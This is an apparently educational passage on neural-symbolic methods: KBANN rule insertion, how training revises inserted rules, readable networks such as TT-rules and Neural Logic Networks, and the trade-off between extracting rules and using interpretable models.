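Extraction doesn't change the network's weights, so it can reveal a fault in the network but can't remove it. Methods like NeuroRule do prune and retrain the network before extraction, and their rules describe the altered network. Extracted rules can be trusted to match the network only as far as someone has measured or proved their fidelity.

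Inserting knowledge requires existing rules, written in a formal language, that address the same decision as the network and use the same information. How strictly the network follows them depends on the method. A fixed structure can enforce a rule permanently, while initial weights enforce it only until training changes them. An added loss term penalizes violations but does not prevent them.

Suppose the inserted rule is "if B and C, then yes". In the row with B, C and D on, the recorded answer is no, so the rule and the data disagree. Let $p$ be the network's output for that row. If the ordinary loss is $-\ln(1-p)$ and the penalty for breaking the rule is $-\lambda \ln p$, their sum is smallest at

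$$p = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the best output is 0.33, which means no, so the network breaks the rule. With $\lambda = 2$, the best output is 0.67, so the network follows the rule even though the data contradict it. The penalty also acts only on the inputs used to compute it, so the network may still break the rule on other inputs.

### From rules to weights in KBANN

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, which uses rules to set a network's structure and starting weights. Final conclusions become output units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units, and the facts in the premises become inputs. The rules can't contain variables or depend on each other in a circle.

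Each rule becomes one unit. A positive premise gets a link with weight $\omega$ and a negated premise one with weight $-\omega$. If the rule has $P$ positive premises, the unit's threshold is

$$\tau = \left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\omega.$$

Towell and Shavlik found that $\omega = 4$ works well. For "if B and C, then yes", $P$ is 2, so both links have a weight of 4 and the threshold is 6. With the logistic function, the unit behaves as follows:

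| Bits on | Weighted sum minus threshold | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 2 | 0.88 |
| only one of them | −2 | 0.12 |
| neither | −6 | 0.002 |

With $\omega = 2$, the same formula gives $2B + 2C > 3$, which is the condition for hidden unit 2 of the small network. "A and not D" has one positive premise and becomes $2A - 2D > 1$, the condition for hidden unit 1. Given the small network's two rules, KBANN would therefore build the same network, but with logistic functions instead of step functions.

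The two rules need separate hidden units because they share a conclusion. If all four bits fed directly into the output with equally strong weights, A alone and B alone would produce the same sum, so a unit that fired for A would also fire for B. KBANN gives each rule its own hidden unit and connects both units to the output with weights of $\omega$ and a threshold of $\omega/2$, so either unit can activate the output. With $\omega = 4$ and logistic units, this network classifies all sixteen inputs correctly, with outputs above 0.82 for every yes and below 0.26 for every no.

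A weight of 4 is too small for some rules. Suppose a rule has five premises that are themselves conclusions of other rules, each with an output of 0.88. The weighted sum is then 5 × 4 × 0.88 = 17.6, just below the threshold of 18, so this rule needs a larger $\omega$.

To cover what the rules may have left out, KBANN then adds any further inputs that an expert considers relevant and, on request, extra hidden units. It also adds zero-weight links between neighboring levels and changes every weight by a tiny random amount. These changes don't noticeably affect the network's answers before training.

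### How training alters an inserted rule

In the example, the added links include one from D to the unit for "B and C". Suppose we train the network on the twenty rows with their recorded answers. For the row with B, C and D on, the network outputs 0.82 but the recorded answer is no. Backpropagation, the standard training method, therefore lowers the weights on the links from B, C and D to the "B and C" unit.

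The five rows with only B and C on have the answer yes, and they push the weights of B and C back up. Nothing pushes D's weight back up, because backpropagation changes an input's weight only when that input is on, and no row with D on has the answer yes. If the other values stay as they were, the unit stops firing for this row once D's weight falls below −2, and the inserted rule becomes "if B and C and not D, then yes".

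This is an improvement only if the recorded answer is correct. If the answer is a data-entry error, training has damaged a correct rule because of a single row.

One can make such changes less likely. Towell and Shavlik experimented with a penalty for moving a weight $w$ away from its starting value $w_0$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{(w-w_0)^2}{1+(w-w_0)^2}.$$

The penalty is $\lambda/2$ for a weight change of 1, $0.9\lambda$ for a change of 3, and never more than $\lambda$. It therefore keeps most weights where they were but still allows a few large changes. This makes the trained network easier to interpret, though the penalty was not used in the reported experiments. In one network, the units that only defined terms were also frozen so that training couldn't change those definitions.

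Training may also leave a wrong rule almost unchanged. A KBANN network starts out with confident answers, and training with the usual squared error barely corrects the wrong ones. If an output is 0.99 and should be 0, the logistic function's slope shrinks the correction by a factor of about 100. Towell and Shavlik therefore used cross-entropy, a loss that avoids this factor.

### What the inserted rules contribute

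The rules that Towell and Shavlik took from the biological literature for the promoter problem were too strict to be useful on their own. They classified none of the 106 DNA strings as promoters, although half were. The rules worked much better as a starting point for training. In *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, Shavlik (1992) reports the errors when each string was tested after training on the other 105. KBANN, which starts from the rules, made 4 errors, an ordinary network made 8, and the decision tree learner ID3 made 19.

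KBANN's advantage was greatest with few training examples. Towell and Shavlik found that with small training sets, its error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's on both promoters and splice junctions. On promoters, KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its error rate with 80, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. With the largest training sets, KBANN's lead on promoters shrank to about four points, and its error rate on splice junctions was two points higher than the ordinary network's. The splice-junction rules were sparse and may have kept the network from finding a better solution.

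To find the source of KBANN's benefit on the promoter problem, Towell and Shavlik kept its structure but replaced the starting weights with random ones. This network did no better than an ordinary one. Connecting an ordinary network mainly to the inputs mentioned in the rules helped somewhat, but it still did worse than KBANN. The benefit apparently requires both the structure and the starting weights.

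They also damaged the promoter rules on purpose. KBANN still did better than an ordinary network when they added one irrelevant premise for every two original ones, but it did worse when they reversed 30% of the premises, for example by turning "A" into "not A". According to Shavlik, the benefit also disappeared once more than a quarter of the premises were missing. An expert who is unsure whether a premise matters should therefore probably include it, as long as it isn't likely to be reversed.

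Inserted rules can also supply knowledge that the data lacks. The twenty rows can't show that D cancels A, but an expert who knows this can insert "if A and not D, then yes".

### Insertion, refinement and extraction

Shavlik combines the two directions in a cycle that inserts roughly correct rules into a network, refines them by training the network on examples, and extracts the improved rules. For example, "if B and C" becomes "if B and C and not D". SUBSET and MofN were designed for the extraction step.

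Other programs, such as EITHER, correct the rules directly, without a network. Towell and Shavlik found that the rules from their cycle were at least as good as those from such programs. Shavlik suggests that adjusting weights gradually is easier than searching through combinations of whole premises, but notes that the result may depend on the problem.

The extracted rules can keep the original names only if each unit keeps its meaning. If a unit called "contact" starts responding to something else during training, a rule that mentions "contact" will mislead readers. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings were usually quite stable, though they cite earlier work by Sutton suggesting this may not hold in general. Shavlik warns that training can also spread one concept over several units, which leaves no single unit to name.

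*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) states that KBANN's knowledge could not be extracted after training because it had become distributed in this way. That conflicts with the results on the promoter problem, where MofN's extraction was inexact but produced rules with high fidelity.

Missing rules remain a weakness of the cycle. If the original rules leave out a whole line of reasoning, the network may have no hidden unit for it. Opitz and Shavlik developed an algorithm that interprets the network during training to decide where to add units.

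### Networks designed to be read

A third option is to choose a network whose rules one can read off directly, such as one with a TELL layer, which has positive weights. This doesn't require any rules in advance, and the extracted rules can match the network exactly.

Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, build a network called TT-rules from small blocks. The calculation inside a block can be complicated, but each block takes at most nine binary inputs and outputs a single bit. One can therefore run every possible input through a block (at most $2^9 = 512$), record the outputs, and simplify the resulting table into a logical formula. This is the same exhaustive check that works for the small network's sixteen inputs, applied to one block at a time.

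The simplification can use facts about the data. In one example, a block gives the rule "born in the UK, did not go to university, not married, and not born in the US". Nobody is born in both countries, so the last premise is unnecessary. TT-rules marks impossible inputs as "don't care", so they can be assigned whichever output makes the formula shorter. An optional further step merges blocks that give nearly the same outputs, after which the rules may no longer match the original network's predictions exactly.

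The table compares large TT-rules models with an ordinary deep network and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one.

| Dataset | Measure | TT-rules | Deep network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending) | AUC | 0.742 | 0.732 | 0.736 |
| Adult (income) | AUC | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.913 |
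| HELOC (credit) | AUC | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.802 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | accuracy | 0.584 | 0.603 | 0.591 |

These exact models can still have many rules. On Adult, a large model had 288 rules, and a smaller one had 130 with about one percentage point less accuracy. GL, a competing rule-based linear model, was at least as accurate as either with 16 rules. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that GL offers a better balance between accuracy and number of rules, but GL failed on their gene expression data, which had more than 20,000 features. TT-rules could handle this data, though one of its models had 9,472 rules.

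TT-rules also adds up scores from its rules, so a single rule may not determine the prediction. One small model for the Adult dataset had four rules, each of which could raise or lower the score by one point. One rule depended on whether a person was born in Peru, Mexico or Nicaragua. Benamira and colleagues point out that the model would probably do poorly in South America, which anyone reading the rules can see before using it there. They edited the rules and added a fifth by hand, which raised the accuracy from 83.6% to 84.6%.

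Neural Logic Networks replace weighted sums with "and" and "or" units. Each weight lies between −1 and 1. In an "and" unit, 1 means that an input must be on, −1 that it must be off, and 0 that it doesn't matter. Leaving aside a term for unobserved causes, such a unit computes

$$c = \prod_{j}\bigl(1 - w_j^{+}(1-x_j)\bigr)\bigl(1 - w_j^{-}x_j\bigr),$$

where $w_j^{+}$ is the weight if it is positive and otherwise 0, and $w_j^{-}$ is the size of the weight if it is negative and otherwise 0. With weights of 1 for A and −1 for D, the formula reduces to $A(1-D)$, which is 1 only for "A and not D". An "or" unit can then combine this with $BC$ to give $1-(1-A(1-D))(1-BC)$, the small network's complete formula.

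During training, the weights can take any value in their range. Afterwards, the program rounds them one at a time to −1, 0 or 1, choosing whichever of two options gives the smaller loss, and removes unnecessary weights. Perreault and colleagues compared the result with RRL, a similar network that has a weighted sum at the output. The F1 score combines how many positive cases a model finds with how many of its positive answers are right.

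| Dataset | F1, Neural Logic Network | Average number of rules | F1, RRL | Average number of rules, RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 8 | 100% | 314 |
| Chess | 99.3% | 9 | 99.5% | 462 |
| MONK's, exactly two of six | 79.2% | 19 | 95.3% | 101 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1% | 7 | 98.9% | 35 |
| Adult | 65.4% | 69 | 80.3% | 2,855 |

In tic-tac-toe, the network had to determine from the final board whether X had won, and it found exactly the eight winning lines. On the MONK's problem, it found only 53% of the 15 correct rules, and on Adult it performed far worse than RRL. Short rules therefore reduce accuracy only slightly where a short logical description exists, but substantially where the answer depends on weighing many factors.

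Two people who train networks on the same data may extract different rules, even if both networks score perfectly, because each set of rules describes its own network. In a preliminary test, one network learned the rows and columns of tic-tac-toe but replaced each diagonal with the rule "if there is no O on this diagonal, X has won", which gives the same answers on finished boards.

Perreault and colleagues merged five networks for kidney disease and found four rules that classify all 400 patients correctly. One is "if the patient has diabetes, then kidney disease". This rule is part of an exact description of the model, but many people with diabetes have healthy kidneys. Perreault and colleagues present the rules as suggestions for experts, not as proven medical facts.

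### Extracting rules to build a new network

In the 2026 paper *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie train a multilayer perceptron, fit a decision tree to its outputs and turn the tree's branches into rules. They then compile the rules into a new network whose units perform the comparisons and logical operations, and training doesn't change these rules.

The first set of rules was longer than necessary, so three methods were tried for shortening it. The first removed rules one at a time or in groups and measured the effect on accuracy. The second kept rules that used the tree's most important features and checked some rules by removing them. The third used Shapley values, which average a rule's contribution over many combinations of the other rules.

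| Version | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94% | 77% |
| All extracted rules | 89% with 14 rules | 72% with 31 rules |
| After removing the three most harmful rules | 92% with 11 rules | 73% with 28 rules |
| Chosen mainly by feature importance | 90% with 5 rules | 66% with 11 rules |
| Chosen by Shapley values | 92% with 4 rules | 73% with 8 rules |

The final accuracies may be slightly too high, because Alsowail and colleagues seem to have used the same test data to choose which rules to remove and to report the results. The accuracies in the removal tests match whole numbers of correct cases out of 171, which is 30% of the 569 cases in the breast cancer dataset.

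The short rule sets describe the new network, but it is unclear how well they describe the original. Alsowail and colleagues call the translation exact in the introduction, but later explain that this applies only to the step from the tree to the rules, and that the tree only approximates the network. They define fidelity but do not report a figure for it. If all the accuracies were measured on the same cases, the four breast cancer rules agree with the original network on between 86% and 98% of them, and the diabetes rules on between 50% and 96%.

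Deleting a "harmful" rule can also raise accuracy by hiding one of the original network's mistakes. This is acceptable if the rules will replace the network, but not if they will be used to audit it.

### When to use which

Extraction suits the audit of an existing network because it is the only one of these approaches that leaves the network unchanged. Insertion suits a new network when there are reliable rules but few examples, as in the promoter problem. Setting the starting weights isn't enough if the rules must hold without exception. In that case, one has to keep the relevant part of the network fixed during training or check the rules afterward. People who are free to choose the model can train a readable network and compare its accuracy with that of an ordinary one.

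Some researchers argue that this last option should be used wherever decisions have serious consequences. In the title of her 2019 article, which Alsowail and colleagues cite, Cynthia Rudin calls for people to stop explaining black boxes in such cases and use interpretable models instead. Benamira and colleagues likewise object that explanations added afterwards are often inexact and can mislead. If extracted rules agree with a network in 95% of cases, they give a different answer from the network for one person in twenty, and nobody can tell which people from the rules alone. A readable model avoids this problem because its own rules produce the decision.

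The strength of this argument depends partly on how well the readable model performs compared with a black box. On three of the four datasets in the comparison above, TT-rules was about as good as an ordinary deep network, so there was little reason to prefer the network. On Adult, however, the Neural Logic Network's F1 score was five points below XGBoost's. A rule set with thousands of rules also offers little practical advantage over a black box, even if it is exact. For a small enough network with binary inputs, extraction can also be exact, which removes the objection about fidelity.

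The main reply is that a better model doesn't explain the decisions of the one in use. Suppose the small network decides on loans and turned down an applicant with only A and D on. A bank could replace it with the readable model "if A, then yes; if B and C, then yes", which agrees with the network on all twenty rows. But that model would have approved the applicant, so it can't explain the refusal. The network refused because D cancels A, and an auditor can find this only by examining the original network.
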